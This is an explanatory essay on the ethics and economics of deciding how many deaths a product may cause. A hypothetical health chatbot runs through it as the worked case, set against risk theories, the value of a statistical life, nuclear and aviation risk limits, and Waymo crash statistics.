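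### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts by assuming that everyone has a right not to be put at risk. To keep this right from forbidding almost everything people do, he asks what could override it. A greater benefit to society is not enough, because others could then exploit the person at risk. Requiring a greater benefit to that person is too strict, because strangers' driving does not benefit her, so she could veto all of it.

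His solution is that people exchange risks. She accepts the risk from other people's driving, and they accept the risk from hers. People can also exchange risks of different kinds. Someone who lives near a factory may never use its products, but may use those of another factory that endangers people elsewhere.

An arrangement can benefit everyone and still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore concludes that nobody should face a risk unless it belongs to an "equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". Anyone who imposes a risk has to justify it to each person who bears it, and can't just show that the total benefits exceed the total harms.

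Hansson calls this proposal preliminary, and he does not say how to measure a fair share or how much of society the system should include. If it includes all of society, a company could excuse almost any risk by pointing to benefits that its victims receive from somebody else. Fried similarly points out that contractualists who want to add up risks over a person's lifetime have not said which activities to include or over what period.

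### Three versions of the health chatbot

The table shows three ways the risk from the health chatbot could be distributed, with 10 deaths caused and 40 prevented in each. In the second, 1 million of the 20 million users are minors, who account for all 10 deaths caused but only two of the 40 prevented. In the third, all 10 deaths are among 300 million people who never use the chatbot. For instance, it might tell a man who has just had a seizure that he can drive, and he might then hit and kill a pedestrian.

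| Who dies | Person at risk | Yearly chance that the chatbot kills them | Yearly chance that it saves them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in general | Any user | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| Minors only | A minor who uses it | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Bystanders only | A non-user | 1 in 30 million | None |

**Users in general.** This version is the easiest to defend, because every user is four times as likely to be saved as killed. Utilitarians and ex ante contractualists would allow it, and ex post contractualists probably could too. The 10 people who die have the strongest possible complaint, but so would the 40 who would die without the chatbot, and Scanlon lets numbers decide between equal complaints. This argument assumes that causing a death is no worse than failing to prevent one, which many philosophers deny. If the chatbot only saved its users time, nobody would have a complaint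 as strong as those of the people who die, and an ex post contractualist would have to forbid it.

Users also choose to use the chatbot, but they can't consent to a risk they don't know about. Fried points out that even informed consent may not settle whether the risk is permissible, because we still have to ask whether someone could reasonably be expected to avoid it. A person who can't afford a doctor may have no good alternative. Scanlon argues that people have less to complain about if others put them in a good position to choose, which includes warning them. This is a moral reason to publish the measured death rate, whether or not the developer also calls it acceptable.

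The families of the 10 might still deserve compensation. According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, ex ante contractualism can't explain why, because the risk was in each victim's interest when they took it. Thomson's view can explain it more easily, since the developer may have infringed the victims' claims without being at fault.

**Minors only.** Minors are now five times as likely to be killed by the chatbot as saved by it. The simplest remedy is to exclude them. This would prevent 10 deaths but lose two rescues, raising the net number of lives saved from 30 to 38, so even a utilitarian would approve.

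The theories disagree if the developer can't tell who is a minor and has to choose between serving everyone and shutting down. A utilitarian would keep the chatbot running because 30 more people would die each year without it. An ex ante contractualist would compare the strongest individual complaints. The chatbot raises a minor's yearly risk of death by 8 in a million, while shutting it down would raise an adult's by 2 in a million. The minor's complaint is four times as strong, so on this view the developer should shut the chatbot down. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) describes the conflict as one between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. It argues that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many such cases, but that making it fit all of them may be impossible.

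Shutting down seems excessive if 30 people would die as a result. But Hansson's requirement still matters, because what makes the adults safer puts the minors at greater risk. The developer would owe the minors a serious effort to find a way to protect them.

A developer that never examined the deaths caused by its chatbot by age group could sincerely tell every user that the chatbot was in their interest. Frick excuses such ignorance only when finding out would cost more than we could reasonably expect anyone to spend. A developer that has the age data doesn't have this excuse. If it states a tolerance, it should also state the risk to any group it knows to be at unusually high risk.

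When the risk falls only on bystanders, the people exposed to it neither chose the chatbot nor gain from it. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which Amish farmers live under a flight path. The farmers rarely benefit from air travel, but a plane could fall on them. Scanlon raised a version of this problem and concluded that banning air travel would be "too confining".

An ex ante contractualist would probably allow this version of the chatbot, because closing it would deprive a user of a chance of rescue sixty times as large as the bystander's chance of being killed. Someone who believes in rights against risk would object much more strongly, since the bystander has not consented to the risk. Hansson would ask whether she benefits fairly from other risks that society runs. Most non-users probably do, because they drive and use products whose manufacture endangers other people, though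 someone who lived like the Amish in the example might not.

Giving every such person a veto would bring back gridlock, as Fried warns. Compensating victims is more practical, though an imperfect remedy for a death. A developer that publishes its death rate per user should also report bystanders' deaths separately, because the per-user rate does not measure the risk to non-users.

### Foreseeing deaths and accepting them

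Suppose that the health chatbot is permissible, and that its developer announces a ceiling of 10 deaths a year. Announcing the ceiling does not mean that the developer intends anyone to die. The developer would be delighted if the chatbot killed nobody, whereas a murderer whose victim survives has failed. The ceiling is a maximum rather than a target, so a developer that caused only three deaths in a year would not have fallen short of its aim.

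Some people think the distinction between foreseeing and intending deaths matters little when the deaths are certain. Fried cites the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, who argues that an activity statistically certain to kill people can amount to knowing killing. But if Heinzerling is right, a developer that expects 10 deaths and doesn't disclose it is as guilty as one that publishes the number.

The best reply is that setting a ceiling expresses a willingness to accept deaths, which predicting them does not. Someone who predicts 10 deaths may think the chatbot should be withdrawn, but a developer that sets a ceiling of 10 has decided in advance that 10 deaths will not be a reason to withdraw it.

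Thomson and McCarthy had suggested that Russian roulette is worse than making toast because the person who plays it intends to impose a risk. Smith imagines a man with a broken toaster who is offered toast if he plays a very low-risk form of Russian roulette on his neighbour. The man wants only the toast, not to endanger the neighbour. Smith argues that if the man agrees, his willingness to impose the risk is "little better than a direct desire to impose it". A developer therefore can't clear itself just by saying that it never intended the deaths.

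But the man in Smith's example acts wrongly because he risks a life for toast. The health chatbot's developer accepts 10 deaths to prevent 40, which is a far better reason. It was also willing to accept those deaths before it announced the ceiling, since it knew about them and kept the chatbot running. The announcement tells the public about this willingness and may hurt the victims' families, but it does not make the developer more willing to accept deaths.

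The reply is stronger when the ceiling is higher than it needs to be. If the chatbot causes 10 deaths and the developer sets a ceiling of 20, the developer is saying it would accept 10 more deaths, without naming any benefit that would justify them. A ceiling of 10 could also become too high. If the developer learns that refusing the most dangerous questions would prevent five of the deaths and lose only two rescues, keeping the old policy means accepting five deaths to save two people.

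## The value of a statistical life

The health chatbot's developer can judge a refusal policy by comparing lives saved with lives lost, because refusals prevent some deaths but also withhold answers that would have saved other people. Other safeguards cost money, such as paying doctors to review worrying conversations or having a second AI model check every answer. The developer could nearly always prevent a few more deaths by spending more, so it needs a way to decide when to stop. Governments have the same problem with road and factory safety. Many use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the total amount a population will pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death.

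### From lives to risks

The term comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), he imagines a six-year-old girl who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas. Strangers will send many small donations to save her. But if hospitals will deteriorate without a new sales tax, causing a few more preventable deaths, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks". The girl is an identified life, while the hospital patients are statistical lives because nobody knows in advance which of them will die.

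Schelling thought economists should not say what a human life was worth, and asked instead what it was worth to reduce the chance of death. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, quotes his next question, "Worth to whom?", and his answer, "to the people who may die".

That answer was less obvious at the time than it seems now. Banzhaf traces the problem back to RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In 1950 a RAND study on bombing the Soviet Union recommended sending huge numbers of cheap, vulnerable planes, partly because its calculations assigned no value to the crews' lives. The Air Force's commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious. In 1963 Schelling's student Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, tried to infer the value of a pilot's life from the Air Force's own spending. Its investment in an ejection capsule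 for one bomber implied a value of at least $1.17 million to $9 million per life, depending on the assumptions.

Carlson also noticed that pilots accepted an extra yearly risk of death of about 1 in 430 to 1 in 215 for $2,280 more pay. Dividing the pay by the risk gives $491,000 to $983,000 per life, but Carlson did not do this calculation. He treated the pilots' choice as one about risk, and only the commanders' choice as one about lives. Schelling then proposed basing public decisions about lives on choices like the pilots'.

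### From wages to a number

Viscusi illustrates the modern calculation with a worker who receives an extra $910 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death. In a group of 10,000 such workers, one dies each year on average, and the group receives $9.1 million in extra pay. The VSL is therefore $9.1 million, or $910 ÷ (1/10,000). Each worker has accepted extra pay for a small risk, and probably none of them would agree to die for $9.1 million.

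Economists estimate the extra pay by comparing jobs with different levels of danger, after adjusting for other differences between the jobs and the people who do them. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) gives an example where the extra pay was explicit. Elephant handlers at the Philadelphia Zoo received an additional $1,000 a year because elephants are the most dangerous animals for zookeepers. Such cases are occasional, and the extra pay is usually small and hard to see. The average American worker faced a yearly risk of death at work of about 1 in 25,000, which at a VSL of $9 million is worth $360. Workers in dangerous jobs have VSLs far below $9 million, while those in safer jobs can have VSLs of $20 million or more.

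The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) set the American figure for transport at $9.1 million in 2012. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version that took effect on 20 March 2026, puts it at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department still uses the 2013 method, so the increase reflects higher prices and incomes, not new research on how people value safety.

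Other agencies use similar figures. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024) compares three agencies' figures in 2022 dollars: $11.0 million at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), $12.5 million at the Department of Transportation and $12.3 million at the Department of Health and Human Services. All three agencies rely heavily on wage studies, so a flaw shared by those studies could distort all three figures without making them disagree.

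### Why courts award less

The VSL is about ten times a worker's lost earnings, which usually make up much of what a court awards for a death. Viscusi explains that the two figures have different purposes. A court awards money after a death, mainly to insure the family against what it has lost, while the VSL is the price people put on avoiding the risk beforehand. People want to stay alive for many reasons besides their pay, so a retired woman with no earnings to lose would still pay for a safer car.

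A regulator that values deaths by lost earnings and medical expenses instead of the VSL can reject rules worth having. In 1982 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed a rule on warning workers about hazards. Viscusi recalls that the agency considered lives too sacred to value, so it counted only the lost earnings and medical expenses from each death. By that count, the rule's costs exceeded its benefits, and the White House budget office rejected it. When the agency appealed, Viscusi redid the analysis with a VSL of $3 million, about ten times the agency's figure for each death. The benefits now exceeded the costs, and the Reagan administration approved the rule. American carmakers, including Ford and General Motors, also once valued deaths by court awards. Viscusi wants companies to use the VSL instead and to have legal protection if they do.

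### When to stop buying safety

A VSL is the most that a developer should spend to prevent one more death. It is not a number of acceptable deaths, and how many deaths remain depends on what safeguards cost. Suppose the health chatbot's developer can buy safeguard A and can then add safeguard B.

| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented | Value of those lives at $14.2 million each |
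|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 million | 4 | $5 million | $56.8 million |
| B, added to A | $90 million | 3 | $30 million | $42.6 million |

A is worth buying and B is not, so six of the ten deaths remain. Nobody had to decide beforehand that six was acceptable. If an engineer found a way to provide B for $40 million, the developer should buy it, and the accepted number of deaths would fall to three even though the VSL had not changed.

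The same reasoning works for a single user. If 20 million users share the cost, A costs each of them $1 a year and cuts their yearly risk of death by 1 in 5 million. Someone with a VSL of $14.2 million would pay up to $2.84 for that reduction. B costs $4.50 per user for a reduction worth $2.13. Viscusi thinks companies should provide the level of safety that consumers would choose if they fully understood the risks, and these users would choose A but not B.

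He uses an example from Stephen Breyer, the former Supreme Court justice, to show why people would want to stop spending more on safety at some point. A rule that costs $100 billion and saves ten lives a year for 40 years costs $250 million per life. Breyer calculates that spending at this rate is equivalent to drivers each paying $48,077 extra for a car that is 5% less likely to kill them.

In this example, a wide range of VSLs leads to the same decision. Below $5 million, the developer should buy neither safeguard and accept 10 deaths. Between $5 million and $30 million, it should buy only A and accept six deaths, and above $30 million it should buy both and accept three. Doubling the Department of Transportation's figure would not change the decision. A real developer would have many more safeguards to choose from, so a small change in the VSL would be more likely to alter the result.

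The developer must also judge each safeguard separately. A and B together cost $110 million and prevent seven deaths, or $15.7 million per death prevented. At a VSL of $14.2 million, a developer that considered only the package would reject it and lose the four lives that A could have saved cheaply. At a VSL of $16 million, the developer would accept the package, even though B costs $30 million per death prevented.

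The number of users also changes the result. With 100 million users, the chatbot would cause 50 deaths without safeguards. A would prevent 20 of these and B another 15. If the safeguards' total costs stayed the same, B would cost only $6 million per death prevented, so the developer should buy both, leaving 15 deaths. That is more than the earlier six, but the rate per user is half as high. A start-up with 2 million users would pay $50 million per death prevented for A, and should buy neither. Companies that used the same VSL could therefore have very different harm rates, so users could not judge how dangerous a product was from a published VSL.

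### Whose costs count

The calculation assumed that the developer's costs were also society's costs, which is often false. Suppose courts award $1.4 million for each death, a tenth of the VSL, and every family sues successfully. Safeguard A would cost the developer $20 million and save it $5.6 million in damages. A developer that cared only about profit and expected no other penalty would not buy A, and all ten people would die.

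Safeguards can also impose costs that don't appear in a company's accounts. If A added ten seconds to each of the billion conversations, users would lose about 2.8 million hours a year. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $56 million, which would raise A's total cost to $76 million, more than its value of $56.8 million.

A developer can also wrongly reject a safeguard by counting its own lost revenue as a cost to society. If $60 million of B's cost is subscription revenue from users who would switch to a rival because they dislike the extra checks, the rival gains what the developer loses. The cost to society is then closer to $30 million, or $10 million per death, and B passes. This estimate ignores any inconvenience to the users who switch and any deaths the rival's product causes. A developer that rejects a safeguard as too expensive should therefore say how much of the expense is its own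 lost revenue.

### Pricing the priceless

Some critics think it is a mistake to put a monetary value on lives. In *Pricing the Priceless*, Ackerman and Heinzerling (2002) object to using cost-benefit analysis in environmental protection. They later argued that governments had in effect created a market in human lives without the consent of the people affected. Ackerman (2004) said that many people view freedom from harmful pollution "as a right, not a commodity". The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that we value things in different ways, and that money is the wrong measure for some of them. On this view, a father who takes a dangerous job to support his children has not put a price on his life.

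Economists mostly reply that refusing to set a price does not avoid the choice between lives and money. Jack Hirshleifer, who worked at RAND, agreed in 1950 that lives and dollars were in many respects incommensurable, "but unfortunately the planners must compare them". Some of his colleagues, Banzhaf writes, preferred to list the most efficient options and let the commanders choose. The chatbot's developer could likewise show its board three options: 10 deaths at no cost, six for $20 million, or three for $110 million. But a board that chose six deaths would be spending $5 million for each death prevented and declining to spend $30 million for each further one. Anderson could fairly answer that this range describes the board's choice but does not justify it.

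Leaving lives out of the calculation can also make them easier to ignore, as the 1982 rule on workplace hazards showed. A larger test came in January 2026, when the EPA said it would stop putting a dollar value on the deaths prevented by its rules on fine particles and ozone, while still estimating what the rules cost industry. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the agency said its earlier estimates had implied more certainty than it had, and that "not monetizing" health effects did not mean ignoring them. Viscusi called the use of a zero value for lives saved "unprecedented" and predicted a "devastating impact" on environmental rules. The agency's stated reason was uncertainty, not the sanctity of life, but it could have conveyed that uncertainty by giving a range of dollar estimates for the benefits instead of none.

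The VSL does not answer the objection that users have not consented to the risk. The workers in Viscusi's example each receive $910 for the risk they run, while the chatbot's users receive no such payment and may not know about the risk. The VSL can help a developer decide which safeguards to buy, but someone who believes in a right not to be put at risk will still ask what entitles the developer to impose the remaining risk.

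### Rich and poor users

Richer people will pay more for safety, so their measured VSL is higher. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* estimates that within the United States, VSL is 5% to 7% higher when income is 10% higher. It also puts the average VSL at $6.4 million in the richest group of countries and $107,000 in the poorest. If all the chatbot's victims lived in the poorest countries and the developer used the local figure, it would value the four lives that A saves at $428,000 in total. It would not spend $20 million to save them, although it would spend that much to save four people in the richest countries.

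Governments usually avoid this result by using one figure for everybody, as *Promoting Equity through Equitable Risk Tradeoffs* notes. A global developer could do the same, but the case for a uniform value is stronger when the people it protects do not have to pay for it. If the developer raised its price by $1 to fund A, a poorer user with a VSL of $107,000 would pay a dollar for a risk reduction she values at two cents, when she might much rather spend it on food or medicine. If shareholders or richer users pay, she gains the protection and loses nothing.

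### Paying for safety and being paid for danger

People may demand more money to accept a new risk than they would pay to remove the same risk. Their wealth limits how much they can pay, but not how much they can demand. Which amount to use depends on what people are entitled to. If users have a right to a chatbot that doesn't endanger them, the relevant amount is what they would demand to give up that right.

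Viscusi replies that the two amounts should be equal for small risks, and cites a study of workers who changed jobs. It found no significant difference in VSL between those who moved to more dangerous jobs and those who moved to safer ones. But these workers chose their new jobs. Chatbot users who learn of a risk they had not agreed to may react more like the Greensboro shoppers, most of whom refused a slightly more dangerous product at any discount. If users demanded only a little more than double the official VSL to accept the risk, safeguard B would pass and the accepted number of deaths would fall from six to three.

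### People who are not workers

Wage studies measure only the choices of people who earn wages. Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* points out that they leave out retired people, and that many older studies also left out women. Extra pay for dangerous work reflects what workers want only if they know the dangers and have other jobs to choose from. Economists still argue about whether dangerous work pays more. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, drew a reply from a reader who thought there was "pretty good evidence" that it does.

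Surveys can include people outside the workforce by asking what they would pay for a small reduction in risk, though respondents don't actually have to pay the amount they name. Neither method deals easily with bystanders. If the chatbot's only victims are pedestrians, even perfectly informed users have no selfish reason to pay $1 for safeguard A, because it would not make them safer. The developer would have to count what the pedestrians would pay, even though they are not its customers.

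The value of a statistical life is even harder to estimate for children, who have no wages and little money, and may not understand the risk, so researchers ask parents instead. The Consumer Product Safety Commission relied on reviews that identified five publications, in which the value of reducing a child's risk was 1.2 to 2.9 times the value for an adult. In 2024 it decided to use $26 million for children, twice the adult figure of $13 million.

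The commission withdrew the policy in February 2026. It said in the Federal Register (2026) that the evidence came from only a handful of surveys, including ones of parents in Milan and Orlando, and concerned deaths from illness rather than product accidents. It also objected that the value assigned to a person's life would halve on their eighteenth birthday, and that the doubling for children could look like a way to inflate the benefits of regulation. Public opposition had ended an earlier age adjustment in 2003, when the EPA tried a 37% lower value for people over 65 and abandoned it after an outcry.

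If all ten of the chatbot's victims were minors and the developer doubled the Department of Transportation's VSL for them, the three lives that B saves would be worth $85.2 million, slightly less than B's $90 million cost. At 2.9 times the VSL, the highest of the survey ratios, they would be worth about $124 million, and the developer should buy B. The developer's decision, and therefore whether three more children died each year, would depend on which survey of parents it relied on.

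## Risk limits in nuclear power and aviation, and comparison with human drivers

A value of a statistical life sets no upper limit on risk, because any number of deaths is acceptable by that calculation if safeguards are expensive enough. Regulators of nuclear power and aircraft also use numerical limits on risk. These limits are absolute because they apply whatever the alternatives are. Under a relative standard, something only has to be safer than what it replaces, as when people compare driverless cars with human drivers.

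### Britain's tolerability bands

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on tolerable risk. Many experts thought the subject too difficult for the public, and some thought discussing it would only provoke objections. HSE published the guidelines anyway in 1988 and revised them in 1992. The revised version, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, divides risks to the public into three bands.

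| One person's yearly risk of death | Band | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable | The activity must change or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Between the two | Tolerable | The operator must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | The regulator seldom asks for more |

The figures are one person's chance of dying in a year, not the chance of an accident. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now oversees British nuclear sites, uses the same two figures for people living near a site. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) applies them to a hypothetical person with the greatest exposure, such as someone living on the site boundary, rather than to the average neighbour.

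HSE took its figures from risks that people already lived with. Few large groups of British workers faced a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000, so HSE made that the limit for workers. It set the public's limit ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, which does not worry most people or change how they behave. A later inquiry into a station at Hinkley Point proposed 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE adopted that figure for new nuclear stations, where it was achievable, and kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general.

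HSE distinguishes "tolerability" from "acceptability". People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit but keep it under review and reduce it when they can, whereas they accept a risk when they are content to leave it roughly as it is. The health chatbot's developer could likewise say that it tolerates 10 deaths a year for now but does not accept them.

### As low as reasonably practicable

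The British system relies mainly on the duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The legal test dates from a 1949 case about a coal mine. The operator weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may stop reducing the risk only when these are in "gross disproportion" to it. ONR has no formula for deciding when a disproportion is gross. It starts from evidence given to the Sizewell inquiry, which suggested that for high risks an operator should spend up to ten times what the safety benefit is worth.

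This test could change the decision about safeguard B, which the developer rejected because it cost 2.1 times the value of the three lives it would save. Under ALARP, the developer would have to show that this cost was grossly disproportionate. If it could not, it would have to buy B, and the chatbot would cause three deaths a year instead of six. The factor of ten might not apply, since the chatbot's risk to each user is low, but the legal duty covers low risks too.

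The upper limits matter less than their prominence suggests. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people*, which applied the bands to other industries in 2001, says they "rarely bite". Construction workers at the time had a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 21,000, a twentieth of the limit for workers. A nuclear site that exceeds a limit doesn't always have to close. Most of ONR's numerical limits are guidance for its inspectors, and switching off a store of hazardous material would not make it safe. An operator above the limit can sometimes continue if it shows that it can't reasonably reduce the risk soon and has a plan to reduce it later.

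HSE describes its scheme as a mixture of ethical approaches. The upper limit gives everyone a right to some protection, whatever the benefits to others. Below that limit, the comparison of costs and benefits matters more. The scheme therefore partly satisfies both utilitarians and people who believe in rights against risk, though HSE based the limit itself on the risks people already run.

### Ten deaths in the lowest band

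The health chatbot's average user has a 1 in 2 million chance each year of dying because of it. This is half the one-in-a-million boundary, so the risk is broadly acceptable by the British figures. HSE gives the similar example of electricity, which kills about one person in a million each year but saves many more by powering lights, heating and life-support machines.

Yet the chatbot kills ten people a year. HSE first proposed the bands for industrial plants, which endanger relatively few people. If 10,000 people live near a plant and each has a one in a million risk of being killed by it each year, the plant will kill one of them every hundred years on average. At the same risk per person, a chatbot with 20 million users would kill 20 people a year, and one with 1.2 billion users, as many as use ChatGPT each week, would kill 1,200. At the upper limit of 1 in 10,000, the chatbot with 20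 million users could kill 2,000 people a year.

HSE recognises that many small risks can add up to a total that society will not accept, but its numerical criteria for large death tolls concern single events. ONR has a separate limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on the chance of an accident at a site killing 100 or more people. The chatbot's victims die one at a time in different places, so a limit of this kind would not apply to them. A developer that borrowed the British bands would need to add a limit on total deaths.

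The bands are more useful for protecting groups at unusually high risk. The chatbot causes the same ten deaths in each row of the table.

| People among whom the deaths occur | Yearly risk to each | British band |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million non-users | 1 in 30 million | Broadly acceptable |
| 20 million users | 1 in 2 million | Broadly acceptable |
| 1 million minors | 1 in 100,000 | Tolerable |
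| 200,000 users with a severe mental illness | 1 in 20,000 | Tolerable |
| 50,000 users with a rarer condition | 1 in 5,000 | Unacceptable |

In the last case, the developer would have to protect those users or exclude them. If it could do neither, it would normally have to close the chatbot, even though the chatbot would still save 40 people a year. Because ONR looks at the most exposed person, the developer also couldn't hide those users' risk in an average over 20 million users.

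### One-tenth of one percent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defined its goal as a fraction of the risks that people already face. Its advisory committee on reactor safety had called for numerical goals in 1979, shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the commission tested a set of goals for two years and issued the final version in 1986.

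The final policy has two numerical objectives. For people living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The commission thought these levels low enough that a plant's neighbours would have no special reason for concern.

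If other accidents kill 1 in 2,000 people a year, the first objective allows a reactor to add a risk of 1 in 2 million, the same as the health chatbot's risk to its average user. If other accidents became twice as common, the reactor could become twice as dangerous and still comply. The objective would also become stricter if other accidents became rarer, without anybody revising it.

The objectives are targets, not limits. The NRC says they do not replace its regulations and should not be the sole basis for licensing a plant.

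The policy also includes the goal that the risk to society from nuclear power should be comparable to or lower than the risk from competing ways to generate electricity. In an early proposal for a numerical limit, the advisory committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. It proposed that a nuclear plant should cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and preferably fewer than two. This limit counts total deaths, unlike the British limits on individual risk, but it would allow more deaths as the industry produced more electricity.

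### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours sounds as though engineers derived it from what an aircraft can achieve. It came instead from accident records and a round-number assumption. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration, traces the figure to British regulators who were certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. They reasoned as follows:

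1. Aircraft had about one severe accident per million flight-hours.
2. Faults in an aircraft's systems caused about 10% of these, or one per 10 million hours. A new design should do no worse.
3. An aircraft might have about 100 different system failures that could each cause a catastrophe. Dividing the allowance equally among them gives each one a limit of one per billion hours.

The third step let regulators decide whether an aircraft complied without analysing all its systems together. The figure of 100 was a guess, and the European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, says it is assumed "arbitrarily". If an aircraft had 1,000 such possible failures, each exactly at its limit, they would together cause one catastrophe per million hours, as many as all causes combined in the original records.

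The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole. The FAA warns that the number is not a goal for the accident rate, and that meeting it is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. Under another rule, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. The FAA has kept the original values because aircraft designed using both the numbers and these other rules have had an acceptable safety record.

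The health chatbot's developer could try the same method. If it allowed 10 deaths per billion conversations and could list 100 kinds of dangerous mistake, it would give each kind a limit of one death per 10 billion conversations. Aircraft engineers can trace how a failed pump or sensor affects a particular aircraft, but the developer would have to list the ways a chatbot could mislead somebody about their health. Every kind of mistake the developer missed would add deaths it had not allowed for.

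### Waymo and the human driver

A common argument for driverless cars is that they need only be safer than human drivers. Human drivers kill many people, so an absolute limit could keep a car off the road even though it would save lives. When HSE published its bands, the average Briton's risk of dying in traffic was 1 in 10,000 a year, the limit for an industrial plant. Driverless cars that cut this risk by 90% would still leave it at 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times the level HSE calls broadly acceptable.

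The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

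The comparison was difficult because driverless car companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the federal government, while people often don't report their crashes to anyone. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies' cars. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on its side. They kept 159, including the doubtful ones, and 64 of those involved a Waymo driving itself. This method depends on judgement, but counting the doubtful crashes made Waymo look worse. The researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company published its mileage.

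Waymo's advantage varied by city.

| City | All crashes per million miles, Waymo and human | Difference | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo and human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 and 4.63 | 76% lower | 0.25 and 1.33 | 81% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 and 4.01 | 71% lower | 0.39 and 1.73 | 77% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 and 2.40 | 35% lower | 0.31 and 1.27 | 76% lower |
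| Austin | 3.60 and 3.48 | 3% higher | 0 and 1.42 | None recorded |

The Austin figures mean little because Waymo had only two crashes there. Waymo's San Francisco figure looks weak, but its advantage in injury crashes is about the same there as in Los Angeles. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police. The injury figures are consistent with that explanation, although they come from only a handful of Waymo crashes.

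Two other differences complicate the comparison. Almost half of the Waymos that crashed had nobody inside, so fewer people could be injured. Almost half of Waymo's crashes also happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The study excluded motorways for both groups but had no data on how many miles each group drove at different speed limits.

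Waymo also publishes its own comparison, which is closer to a count of serious harm. In early 2026, it reported 0.02 crashes causing serious injury or worse per million miles, about 90% below the human benchmark of 0.22. Among the four cities, San Francisco has the highest rate of these crashes for human drivers, although it has the fewest police-reported crashes per mile. A city's human baseline can therefore look strict or lenient depending on which harm the company counts.

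### Deaths involving driverless cars

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash between 2021 and 2024. Human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over the same distance, so this record is too short to show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people.

A later case shows why it matters whether a count includes all deaths or only those the car caused. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), police in Dallas said a car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. A count of deaths in crashes involving Waymo would include him, but on the police account, a count of deaths caused by Waymo probably would not.

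In October 2025 Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said she thought society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi. She was predicting the public's reaction and did not say how many deaths Waymo itself would consider acceptable. Past reactions give some reason to doubt her prediction. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and later a car from another company, Cruise, dragged a pedestrian whom a different vehicle had thrown into its path. Teoh and colleagues note that these two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both programmes.

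Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that Americans have expected driverless cars to be "flawless" while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

Surveys support part of his complaint. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either human-driven or self-driving cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be equally acceptable. The traffic risk had to be about a hundred times lower than it is now for half of the participants to accept it.

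Whether Waymo is already four times as safe depends on the measure. In the IIHS study, human drivers had about three times as many crashes per mile as Waymo and five times as many injury crashes. In Waymo's own figures, human drivers had eleven times as many serious-injury crashes.

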